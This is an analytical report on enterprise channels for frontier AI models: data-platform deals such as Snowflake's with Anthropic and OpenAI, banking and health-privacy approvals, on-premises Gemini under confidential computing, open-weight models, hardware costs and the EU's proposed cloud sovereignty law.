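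Staff can paste records into the chat by hand. This may work for a two-page letter but is hopeless for a file of several hundred documents, and it often breaks the organisation's rules. The thorough approach is to copy the records into the new supplier's system. The organisation then has to sign a contract covering the data, build a connection that keeps the copy current, and recreate its access rules in the supplier's system. It also has to update those rules constantly. When a manager changes departments and loses access to a file in the organisation's own system, the manager must also lose access to the supplier's copy.

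A governed-data environment avoids a second copy of the data because the platform that already holds it also offers the model. Snowflake and Databricks mostly hold data that companies collect for analysis. Microsoft 365 holds emails and documents, and its Copilot assistant searches those the user can already open. IDM's *Anthropic and Snowflake launch joint push for enterprise AI agents* names Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio as direct competitors to Snowflake's offer. Palantir's Maven applies a similar idea on military networks.

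### Agreements and disclosed use

Snowflake, for example, announced a multi-year, $200 million deal on 3 December 2025 to offer Claude to its more than 12,600 customers on all three big clouds (Snowflake, 2025). It signed a deal of the same size with OpenAI on 2 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), this deal brings its models directly into Snowflake. Until then, OpenAI's models had reached Snowflake largely through Microsoft's Azure, as SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake bypasses Microsoft to strike $200M multiyear deal with OpenAI* (2026) reported.

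On 4 June, four months after the OpenAI deal, Snowflake (2026) announced that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, were generally available on its platform. GPT-5.5 had become generally available on Amazon Bedrock three days earlier. As with the cloud channels, setting up access took months, and the next model then arrived on its release day, though only in private preview.

Spread over several years, $200 million would be a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. But if the figure is a minimum commitment, actual spending could be much higher.

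Snowflake reported in December 2025 that thousands of its customers were processing trillions of Claude tokens a month. That averages something like a billion tokens per customer per month, or more than a million pages of text. A few very heavy users probably account for much of that, and agents that read the same tables repeatedly raise the count. By June, according to Snowflake (2026), its coding agent, Cortex Code, had more than 7,100 users, and the company had more than 13,900 customers. Even if every user worked for a different customer, only about half of the customers would have been using it. Cortex Code also runs on models other than Claude.

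The named customers' statements are less informative. The security firm eSentire describes a working system in which Claude handles the first level of threat investigations. The payments company Block says that its teams can use Claude to investigate compliance and security issues. Basis, an advertising software company, says only that Claude in Snowflake "would empower" it. None of the customers quoted in the June announcement says how much it uses Claude or how long approval took. There is even less evidence about the use of OpenAI's models. Snowflake (2026) named Canva and WHOOP as future users when the deal was signed, and in June it was still describing organisations that were preparing to use the models.

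### One question about a client file

An analyst at an imaginary bank that keeps its client data on Snowflake wants to know whether a haulage company has come close to breaking a covenant since March.

The platform first checks the role under which the analyst has logged in, say corporate lending, which determines the tables and documents the analyst may read. The model then plans how to answer the question and works out what data it needs, as ITdaily's *Snowflake and Anthropic drastically expand collaboration around Claude* describes. Here it needs the covenant's terms, the quarterly accounts and the current debt.

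The model also needs the bank's definition of "debt". One department may count leased lorries as debt while another leaves them out, and that choice could determine whether the covenant has been breached. Snowflake stores such definitions in what it calls a semantic layer, so that the model doesn't have to infer them. The company says this greatly reduces errors, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements.

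The next step is retrieval. Suppose the client's file contains 40 documents, and six of them belong to a team advising another company on a takeover of the haulier. Lenders must not see those six. The platform searches with the analyst's own permissions, so it returns passages only from the other 34. Because the six secret documents never enter the prompt, no cleverly worded question can get the model to reveal them. This is much safer than giving the model everything and instructing it to withhold some of it, but the answer may be incomplete without the analyst knowing.

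The platform then sends the question and the retrieved passages to the model for inference, the step in which the model produces its answer. Snowflake says that it manages the connection to OpenAI's models itself, under the same access, encryption and audit controls as the data. The bank still has to find out who the inference operator is and where the machines are. Anthropic says Claude reaches Snowflake's customers across Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, so a cloud provider may also be involved. In its June announcement, Snowflake offered OpenAI's models to customers on any cloud but said the models were still to come to AWS, so a customer on AWS had reason to ask whether its prompts would leave AWS.

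Finally, the platform logs who asked, which data the search accessed and what it returned. The question, the answer and the log are new records about a client, and the bank has to decide how long to keep them. The analyst reads the answer, checks it against the accounts and decides whether to call the client.

### The approvals that remain

Snowflake promises its AWS customers "no new security reviews, no new compliance frameworks" when they add OpenAI's models. This claim is only partly right.

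| Check | With a new supplier | On a platform the organisation already uses |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the place where the data sits | Full review | Mostly done already |
| Contract for personal data | New contract | Check that the existing one covers AI functions and the model's operator |
| Access rules | Build them again | Reuse them, after looking for mistakes |
| The intended use of the model | Full check | Full check |
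| Retention of prompts and answers | New terms | New terms, or a check that the old ones apply |

HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles patients' data on its behalf. A hospital that already has one with its data platform avoids a negotiation, but the platform needs its own agreement with any subcontractor that sees the data, which can include the company running the model. The director of the federal office that enforces HIPAA said in 2026 that the law's Security Rule applies to AI as it does to other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). The office listed the exposure of patient data without such an agreement as one of the main risks.

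A January 2025 proposal would require hospitals to revise these contracts and obtain written confirmation of their suppliers' safeguards at least once a year. The government had aimed to finish in May 2026 but now projects July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The existing Security Rule stays fully enforceable in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. A separate change gives patients faster access to their own records, as Hughes (2026) reported in November in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. This may help a patient who wants to show those records to a chatbot, but a hospital still needs its own contract with a supplier.

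In 2011, US regulators published guidance on how banks should test the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, complained that supervisors applied this guidance and the guidance on outside suppliers inconsistently, and called the lack of clarity a barrier. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing fast. It also says that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it.

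For more than six months, that left no specific federal guidance on testing a chatbot or an agent. On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners, named after the US administration's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank could scale its controls to the harm a failure would do, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes. By that standard, the analyst's question about the haulier should need fairly light controls, as long as a person checks the answer before anyone acts on it.

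The OCC's framework isn't binding on banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it conflicts with the promise of "no new compliance" work. It suggests that a bank revisit its privacy checks whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes, and adding a frontier model to an existing platform changes at least one of those.

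The OCC's examiners also cover only a minority of banks, though these include the largest. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk levels in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By June, examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators as stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. A bank's risk department will probably prepare for examiners' questions whether or not the documents behind them are binding.

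An organisation can have duties both to delete data and to preserve it. A client's contract may require a bank to delete confidential material after a set period, or forbid suppliers to store it at all. The bank then has to trace every copy, including prompts, answers, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that a search system stores to represent a text's meaning). Morgan Lewis warns that a health organisation that deletes underlying data could face questions about its duty to preserve evidence for litigation. An existing platform helps because the organisation has usually set retention rules there already, but it must still check that they cover the new kinds of record.

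Neither HIPAA nor the OCC's framework sets a number of days for approving a model, so the wait depends mostly on the organisation's own staff, and published figures are scarce. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank needs 60 days to vet a new supplier, then 30 to agree a data contract, then 45 to check the intended use. If its existing platform makes the first two steps unnecessary, P(c) falls from 135 days to 45. The platform then gives earlier access than the developer's own service if the model reaches it less than 90 days after release.

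### Messy data and strict security in the Stanford interviews

The Stanford playbook by Pereira and colleagues has some of the best available detail on how such projects work. Its 51 cases come from 41 organisations in seven countries. Each system had to have been live and in regular use for at least three months, with measured benefits and the potential to spread to other teams or sites. The researchers held at least one 60-minute interview per company and also used company documents, but most of the data is self-reported. Some interviewees were suppliers describing a customer's project. For example, an executive at a technology services firm gave much of the account of the logistics company and its repair invoices.

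Only 6% of the projects had data that was fully ready for AI. Where the researchers could tell how the data was stored, it was scattered over several systems with different owners in 59% of cases and all in one place in only 16%. Organisations that connected their scattered data did as well as those that centralised it. Language models often did part of the cleaning, and in 88% of cases they made it possible to use data that older tools could not handle, such as scanned forms and recorded calls.

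One construction services company wanted AI to match its technicians' requests for parts to a catalogue. The requests arrived on paper, in emails and in spreadsheets, and the catalogue was unreliable. The company built a pipeline that extracted the text, cleaned it with a language model, looked for approximate matches and sent the doubtful ones to a person. Pereira and colleagues count this as a success, but the 30% productivity gain they give is a projection over three to five years, which seems inconsistent with their requirement that benefits be measured.

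These findings weaken one argument for governed-data platforms, which is that a company must first gather all its data in one tidy place. They don't show that data quality is unimportant, since data preparation still accounted for 21% of the delay factors in the study, the same share as regulation and compliance.

The playbook is more positive about security than its own numbers justify. It concludes that strict requirements later allowed projects to use sensitive data that was otherwise off limits. Yet its appendix lists legal or compliance teams blocking a project as a cause of failure in 18% of cases, with delays of months. The playbook also finds that security stopped none of the projects, which is consistent with the 18% figure if the blocked projects were earlier attempts by organisations that later succeeded. Legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were also the most common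 source of resistance, at 35%, compared with 23% for the system's intended users. These departments often became supporters once they had a role in governing the system.

The researchers could not quantify the delays that security caused, but they do compare similar projects. A technology company launched an AI customer support system in six months, while a large bank said such projects took it several years. The logistics company had its invoice system in production after eight weeks. But these organisations differ in so many ways that security rules alone can't explain the gap.

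The bias from studying only successes can be large. In a hypothetical example, 100 projects run under strict security rules and 100 under light ones. Under the strict rules, 30 succeed, 40 are abandoned while waiting for approval and 30 fail for other reasons. Under the light rules, 50 succeed. A researcher who interviews all 80 successful teams will find that security stopped none of their projects, even though 20 fewer projects succeeded under the strict rules. The finding about scattered data has the same weakness, because companies that failed to connect their systems are missing from the comparison.

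Reported approval times will also tend to be too short, since a project that started in 2024 and needs three years was not finished in time to be included. A better study would follow every project that a group of organisations started in a given year, including those they abandoned.

The playbook also gives inconsistent dates for its research. One chapter says the interviews ran from August 2025 to February 2026, while another says the data collection ran from August 2024 to January 2025. In either case, most or all of the interviews took place before Snowflake's agreement with OpenAI. The playbook is useful on how organisations prepare data and handle objections, but it therefore can't show whether organisations start using a frontier model faster on a data platform than they would the same model elsewhere.

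### Where the platform's controls end

The channel does not help an organisation that has kept its records off such platforms. The US retail bank whose policy ruled out everything beyond its own firewall could not have used Snowflake either, because Snowflake is also a cloud service.

For organisations that already have their data on a platform, AI makes old mistakes in the permissions more serious. A platform enforces the permissions people have set, even if they set them by mistake. Suppose someone once saved a spreadsheet of directors' salaries in a folder open to all 5,000 employees, and for years nobody opened it because nobody knew it was there. Once the company switches on an AI assistant that searches every folder, an employee who asks what the directors earn may get the answer in seconds, without the system breaking any rule. The log will show who saw the figures, but only afterwards.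 A careful organisation therefore reviews its permissions first or starts with a small, well-checked set of data, and either choice uses up some of the time the platform saved.

Most organisations also have more than one platform. The imaginary bank may keep its clients' accounts in Snowflake, its loan agreements in Microsoft 365 and its payments in a system from the 1990s. A model inside Snowflake can read only the accounts unless the bank connects the systems or moves the other records, which brings back the original problem. A telecoms company in the Stanford interviews chose to connect its systems. It built separate knowledge bases for different types of equipment and let its AI agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to data and tools. For a bank, the harder part would be permissions, since each system has its own list of who may see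 what, and no single log would show the whole request.

Agents are even harder to deploy when they have to act. A supermarket chain in the same interviews replaced its human buyer with an agent that uses stock, sales and supplier data to decide what to order. If the bank wanted an agent to write to the haulier, record the covenant problem and lower the client's credit limit, the agent would need accounts in the email and credit systems, where Snowflake's permissions do not apply. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. The bank might therefore use a model to answer the analyst's question within weeks of its release, but still take many months to let an agent change the credit limit.

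## Running models on an organisation's own hardware

The US retail bank that allowed nothing outside its firewall had to disguise its customers' details before sending any text to the cloud, which it would not have needed to do with a good enough model on its own machines. Some organisations also have legal reasons to keep data in-house, and others want speed. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), the chief executive of Samsung SDS, an IT company, says it runs Google's Gemini locally to analyse factory sensor data and predict when machines will need repair. The chief executive calls the improvement significant but gives no figure.

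Installing a closed model on a customer's premises is risky for the developer. The model's weights, its trained parameters, are stored as large files. When the model runs in the developer's cloud, customers send and receive text without access to the weights. On the customer's premises, the customer's administrators control the hardware and operating system. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards through further training, and the developer could not recall the copy.

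Encrypting the disk protects a model's weights only while they are in storage. To run the model at a useful speed, the chips need the weights decrypted, and on an ordinary server an administrator can read whatever is in memory.

### Shipping a model without giving it away

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep a program's memory unreadable to everyone else on the machine, including the machine's owner. A protected model typically starts up as follows:

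1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems, so the customer's disk holds only scrambled files.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed computer within the computer. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The chip produces a signed report on itself and on the software it has loaded. This step is called remote attestation. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so a counterfeit can't produce it, and any change to the software changes the report.
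4. The developer's server compares the report with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights into its protected memory and starts to take requests. When the power goes off, the decrypted copy disappears.

For Gemini, Google combines Intel's version of the technology on the main processors with Nvidia's on the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation. Dell, which makes the servers, says the model and the data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. The same features also protect customers' prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, so an administrator should not be able to read a colleague's questions from memory.

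All of these companies sell the system, and the threat is unusually hard to defend against. A cloud provider has to keep intruders away from its machines, but here the attacker could be the customer, who has the machine in a locked room and years to work on it. A developer that doubts the protection can limit its losses by shipping only smaller or older models, which would make the channel slower or weaker even where the technology works.

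The connected version of Google's product also needs a working internet connection so that Google can keep checking that nobody has tampered with the server. If the connection drops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud. A factory whose internet cable was cut would therefore lose the model about half an hour later, even though the server, the data and the staff are all in the same building.

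### Updates at an air-gapped site

An air-gapped site can't send Google regular proof of anything, so the developer has to put the checks inside the site or rely more on the hardware and the customer's honesty. Google supplies the hardware for its air-gapped version, while customers of the connected version provide their own.

Someone also has to bring each new model to the organisation's hardware. *OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software* (Miller, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with o3, one of its reasoning models, at a US national laboratory. Engineers carried the weights into a facility that bans phones and other electronics, then installed them on the laboratory's supercomputer.

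Carrying a model into a site by hand is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The work before and after probably takes much longer, because the site has to check that the files are genuine and free of malware, try the model on a test system, and get approval to put it into service.

An organisation may also have to update the platform the model runs on. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* applies only to version 1.14.4 and later of the air-gapped platform, so a site on an older version has to upgrade first. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), dated 27 July, list new features and known faults, including one that can make the deletion of a cluster of machines hang. An administrator who can't quickly download a fix has good reason to wait until other sites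 have tried a release.

At an air-gapped site, updates can be automatic only after somebody has brought the files in. Press coverage can make the process sound easier than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), for example, mentions "zero-touch updates" as a feature of Google Distributed Cloud.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

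In 2025, Google announced that it was making Gemini available on Google Distributed Cloud, the version of its cloud that runs on customers' premises. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) said that organisations that had to keep their data on site had until then been limited to open models, and usually had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model to become available on premises.

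| Date | Air-gapped sites | Connected sites |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Google announces Gemini, with a public preview planned for the third quarter | Same |
| 27 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro generally available | Preview |
| 22 April 2026 | Gemini already supported | Latest Flash models in preview on newer Nvidia hardware |
| 30 October 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash reported as generally available | No change reported |

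Google's version for air-gapped sites reached general availability 140 days after it was announced, in the quarter for which Google had promised a preview. The connected version, which sounds easier, has matured more slowly. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date its public preview to 3 September 2025 and warn that deploying a model might fail intermittently. Nearly eight months later, the latest Flash models were still in preview there. Google may have put defence and intelligence customers first, and it has fewer configurations to support when it supplies the hardware itself.

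The delay for later models is easier to measure. Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available in the ordinary cloud on 19 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 30 October that the model was generally available on air-gapped sites, so the channel delay was at most 164 days, or about 5.4 months. By then Google had released two newer versions of Flash: Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*) and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 September (Constantin, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*).

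Suppose an air-gapped site installs a new model every six months, each 5.4 months after its cloud release. Its model is then 5.4 + 3 = 8.4 months old on average, by the version-lag formula. In the ordinary cloud, the three Flash releases came 63 and 43 days apart, or about 1.7 months on average, so a customer who always switches on release day uses a model that is 0.9 months old on average. The version lag is the difference, about seven and a half months. This estimate depends on the delay of a single model and an assumed refresh schedule. If the next model took only three months to arrive, the lag would fall to about five months.

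Flash is also Google's faster and cheaper line. The 2025 launch included a Pro model, but Google's announcements of April and October 2026 mention only Flash among the new Gemini models. The reason could be the risk of theft, the limits of a small installation or customer demand. An organisation that needs Google's strongest model is therefore more than seven and a half months behind.

Local versions also lack some features available in the cloud. Google Cloud's description of the connected version lists one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can handle up to 128,000 tokens of text at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash in the ordinary cloud accepts about eight times as much. A lawyer could give the cloud model a case file of well over a thousand pages, but would have to split it up for the local one. Dell has said that work is still under way on longer inputs, Google's command-line tool for programmers,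 and clusters of several servers. Air-gapped sites have also had to wait for a tool that searches their own documents. Google planned to preview one in the third quarter of 2025, and a similar one was still in preview in October 2026.

Cirrascale, which rents out AI hardware, introduced a smaller installation in April 2026. It is a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, certified by Google and disconnected from the internet and Google's cloud. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reported that the preview would start at once and that the company expected general availability in June or July. Customers can put the server in their own building or in one of Cirrascale's data centres. Hosting it in a Cirrascale data centre is not "on-premises" in the usual sense, and a bank whose rules forbid hardware outside its firewall could not use that option.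 But it may suit a clinic that needs an isolated machine and has nowhere to put one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

According to TechTarget, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported on-premises use of its latest models in April 2025. Anthropic has since introduced a version of Claude that AWS operates in customers' own data centres.

OpenAI installed o3, a closed model, on a national laboratory's hardware, but that was a single custom project rather than a product that a hospital could order. Its partnership with the server maker Dell sounds closer to such a product. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that Codex, its coding agent, would connect to Dell's platform for storing and governing data on customers' premises. A Dell executive said in the announcement that customers could deploy AI "where enterprise data already lives, within their premises".

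The announcement describes links between OpenAI's products and the customer's data, but does not commit OpenAI to installing its models on the customer's machines. An agent can read files in a company's server room while its model runs elsewhere, in which case the relevant passages still leave the building. A buyer with a strict data policy should first ask where inference happens.

Several developers now reach customers through Dell. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* presents Gemini 3 Flash as one of a range of models for on-premises, sovereign and hybrid systems. Customers for Dell's on-premises AI equipment include Samsung Electronics, the drug maker Eli Lilly and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*. These purchases show that large companies want their own AI hardware, but not which models they run on it.

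### Open-weight models as a channel

An organisation can choose a model whose weights are already public, so the developer doesn't need to guard them against theft. The organisation's engineers download the files, copy them to a server and run them, without remote attestation or a visit from the developer's technician. They can also train the model further on the organisation's own records. The model keeps working if the internet goes down or the developer closes. A hospital that has carefully tested one version can keep using it for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model can retire old versions.

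The porting delay, D(c), can therefore be close to zero, but the customer takes on work that a cloud provider would otherwise do, such as tuning the software for speed, adding safeguards and fixing faults. The security department still has to approve the model and may object to where it came from. Customers of Google's air-gapped platform can leave some of this work to Google, because the platform also supports open models, including Mistral's models and Google's Gemma.

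The main drawback is capability, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. But a fair comparison for an air-gapped site has to use the closed model that the site can actually get. Let g be the number of months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, and t the number of months by which a Flash model trails it on its own release day. With a channel delay of 5.4 months, the closed model is the more advanced of the two on arrival only if

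5.4 + t < g.

If g is six months, the Flash model must trail the frontier by less than about 18 days on its release day to be ahead. If g is nine months, it can trail by up to 3.6 months. So open-weight models may be much more competitive on isolated hardware than in the cloud, where customers can use the newest closed model on the day of its release. The value of g also depends on the task. An open-weight model that is good enough at summarising maintenance reports may be a poor choice for finding faults in software.

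### When owning the hardware pays

A company that is free to use the cloud can compare the two options by cost. With its own server, it pays a roughly fixed amount each month and saves the price of every token it no longer buys. It breaks even when

monthly volume = F / s,

where F is the fixed monthly cost and s is the saving per million tokens. The saving is the cloud price minus any extra cost of processing a million tokens locally. In Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, the company advertises Gemini with one licence per server, so the extra cost is close to zero if F already includes electricity.

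In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the model's cloud price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. If input makes up 80% of a company's tokens, the average price is 0.8 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 9 = $3.00 per million tokens.

The fixed costs in this example are assumptions. A server that costs $480,000 and lasts four years comes to $10,000 a month. The licence, electricity, space and part of an engineer's salary add another $20,000. With F at $30,000 and s at $3, the company breaks even at 10,000 million, or 10 billion, tokens a month.

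The break-even volume depends heavily on the mix of input and output tokens. If 95% of the tokens are input, as they might be for a system that reads contracts and gives one-line answers, the average cloud price falls to about $1.88 and the break-even volume rises to 16 billion tokens. With equal amounts of input and output, the break-even volume falls to 5.7 billion.

Idle time matters even more. Suppose that the server can process at most 20 billion tokens a month if it runs day and night.

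| Share of capacity used | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 billion | $1.50 |
| 50% | 10 billion | $3.00 |
| 25% | 5 billion | $6.00 |
| 5% | 1 billion | $30.00 |

A server used only in office hours is busy for about a quarter of the month, so its tokens cost twice the cloud price. The bottom row is close to the average for Snowflake customers using Claude in late 2025. On these assumptions, such a company would pay ten times the cloud price.

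When one customer's demand is low, a large provider can use the spare capacity for another customer's work. SiliconANGLE reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had brought its inference costs below $1 per million tokens, partly by mixing different types of hardware. The company in the example can't match that cost even if its server is in constant use.

Whether owning the server saves money also depends on future cloud prices. According to Willison, Gemini 3.5 Flash costs three times as much as the preview of Gemini 3 Flash did. If the cloud price fell back to the older level, the average would be $1 per million tokens and the break-even volume would be 30 billion tokens, more than the server in the example can process. Each installation of Google's connected version consists of one machine, so a hospital that can't tolerate an outage needs a second, which nearly doubles F and raises the break-even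 volume further.

Using an open-weight model removes the licence fee from the fixed cost, F. But cloud companies also host open-weight models, often for less than closed ones, so the saving per token from running a model on the organisation's own hardware can shrink by a larger proportion than F does.

Cost alone will therefore rarely justify a private server for an ordinary office. It can for a company with heavy, steady work, such as a manufacturer that analyses sensor data around the clock. Organisations whose rules exclude the cloud have to compare the $30,000 a month with the value of work they otherwise couldn't give to a closed model, rather than work out a break-even volume.

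### Waiting for the machine

A customer with a cloud account can try a new model within minutes after it becomes available. To run the connected version of Gemini on their own hardware, Google Cloud customers must buy and install a certified server before ordering the software. They then give Google the server's identification numbers and schedule a visit from a technician, who installs and configures the software.

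The server must match Google's specification exactly. It has eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, two 64-core processors, 2 terabytes of working memory and roughly 125 terabytes of flash storage. The 2026 shortage of memory chips matters because the working memory, the storage and the GPUs' own fast memory are all made of them. One missing component delays the whole server, and the customer can't substitute whatever the supplier has in stock. The server also has six 2,800-watt power supplies, so an older server room may need new wiring or cooling before delivery.

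Suppose delivery takes 16 weeks, and installation, the software order and the technician's visit take another four. Staff can then use the model 20 weeks after the purchase. A ten-week security review adds no delay if it runs during those 20 weeks. If the chip shortage adds eight weeks to delivery, the project finishes eight weeks later.

Cloud customers also face shortages, as those waiting for Claude capacity on Foundry found. But a provider that orders thousands of servers can spread the effect of a late delivery across many customers, while a hospital that has ordered one server has nothing to use until it arrives. If its rules allow, the hospital may avoid the wait by renting a machine already in Cirrascale's data centre.

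The customer waits for delivery only once if later models run on the same server, which isn't certain. Google's documentation for the connected version specifies H200 GPUs, but in April 2026 Sambi announced the latest Flash models for connected sites on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra hardware. Unless Google also brings those models to the older machines, a customer who bought an H200 server in 2025 would have to order another server and wait for delivery again to use them.

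## Borders, sovereign clouds and government limits on release

A European hospital that can't justify buying its own server can look for a cloud that keeps patient records under European control. Providers call many such services "sovereign", but buyers use the word for three different demands. Some want their data to stay in the country, or at least in the EU. Others want local staff to run the service. The strictest want a provider that no foreign government can order to hand over data or shut down the service. A cloud can meet one demand and fail the others, and buyers with stricter demands have fewer frontier models to choose from.

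### Location, staff and legal control

Location is the easiest demand to write into a contract. The buyer has to ask both where the provider stores prompts and answers and where it processes them, because the two places can differ. For example, a deployment of Claude on Microsoft Foundry with a Swedish address could still process data anywhere.

Local operation concerns who can access the machines. A support engineer in Seattle with administrator access to a server in Frankfurt may be able to copy a log of prompts that is supposed to stay in Germany. A provider can prevent this by giving access only to staff who live and work in the EU.

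Legal control depends largely on who owns the provider. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Local servers and staff don't prevent this if the American parent company can obtain the data. AWS's European sovereign cloud, for example, has its own infrastructure and EU-based staff but still belongs to Amazon.

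Encryption solves less of this problem for AI than for storage. A hospital that holds its own keys can store files in an American cloud without the provider being able to read them. But a model has to work on readable text, so the prompt is exposed during processing unless the chips themselves isolate it. Deleting the text straight afterwards leaves less to hand over later, but Anthropic keeps prompts to its Fable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company needs them to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A customer who picks Fable over an older Claude model with zero retention therefore leaves more text that a US order could obtain.

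A foreign government could also order a provider to stop the service. Buyers may differ on whether this risk or disclosure matters more. A law firm may fear disclosure more, while a hospital that schedules operations through an AI system may worry more about suddenly losing access to it.

### What European buyers can get

| Offer | Frontier models | Processing in the EU | Only EU staff | Free from US orders |
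|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Azure, EU data zone | OpenAI's | Yes | The zone does not promise it | No |
| Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI | Anthropic's | Yes, in a suitable European deployment | The deployment does not promise it | No |
| Claude on Foundry, at its June 2026 launch | Anthropic's | No guarantee | No | No |
| Open-weight model at a European-owned provider | None of the closed ones | Yes | Yes, if the provider hires locally | Mostly |

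InfoQ reports the contrast between Foundry and the other two American clouds. AWS's European sovereign cloud could change the entry in the staff column to "yes", but a buyer has to check that cloud's model list, not the general one for Bedrock.

No offer in the table provides a closed American model that is free from US orders, and probably none could, because US law binds the developer as well as the cloud provider. An air-gapped copy of Gemini comes closest because Google can't hand over prompts from a site it can't reach, but the US government could still stop Google from supplying the next version.

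Buyers who insist on full legal control are therefore left with open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier. Even these come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out. They also reach European users through GitHub and Hugging Face, which are US-based platforms. If those platforms closed to Europeans, a hospital could keep using its downloaded copy but would have to find another source for the next version.

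### The EU's proposed cloud law

The European Commission wants public bodies to sort their cloud services by these same demands. It published its proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, on 3 June 2026. According to the Commission, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since, while three foreign companies hold over 70%.

The proposal defines four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes the requirements of those below it. The table is based on Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

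| Level | Location and staff | Ownership and foreign orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Foreign-controlled providers must guarantee that they need not report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU as well | Foreign-controlled providers need legal and technical barriers against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls |
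| 3 | As level 2 | EU ownership and control, or control from a country the Commission has approved |
| 4 | As level 2 | EU control without exceptions, and no foreign control over the software's development |

Providers may assess themselves for level 1. From level 2 up, they need an independent audit, which the auditor reviews every year, and a certificate under an EU scheme that does not exist yet.

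American clouds could probably reach level 1 and perhaps level 2. Level 3 looks much harder, because the Commission could approve a foreign country only if it had no power to make a provider disrupt its service or to impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". Nine days after the Commission published these conditions, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the withdrawal strengthened the sovereignty agenda more than any policy paper could have.

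The levels apply to cloud services, and their effect on the models those services host is less clear. A European-owned cloud at level 3 could in principle host Claude, if Anthropic trusted it with the weights. At level 4, the provider has to show that nobody abroad controls the design or maintenance of its software components. If auditors count a model as a component, level 4 would exclude every closed American model. An open-weight model might pass if the provider took over its maintenance.

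Nearly all cloud services sold to the public sector would need level 1. Governments would require higher levels only for activities that help preserve public order, which they would identify in risk assessments. Private companies have no such duty for now, though the Commission could later require assessments in certain sectors. Public buyers would also award points for European technology, with a suggested maximum of 15 out of 120.

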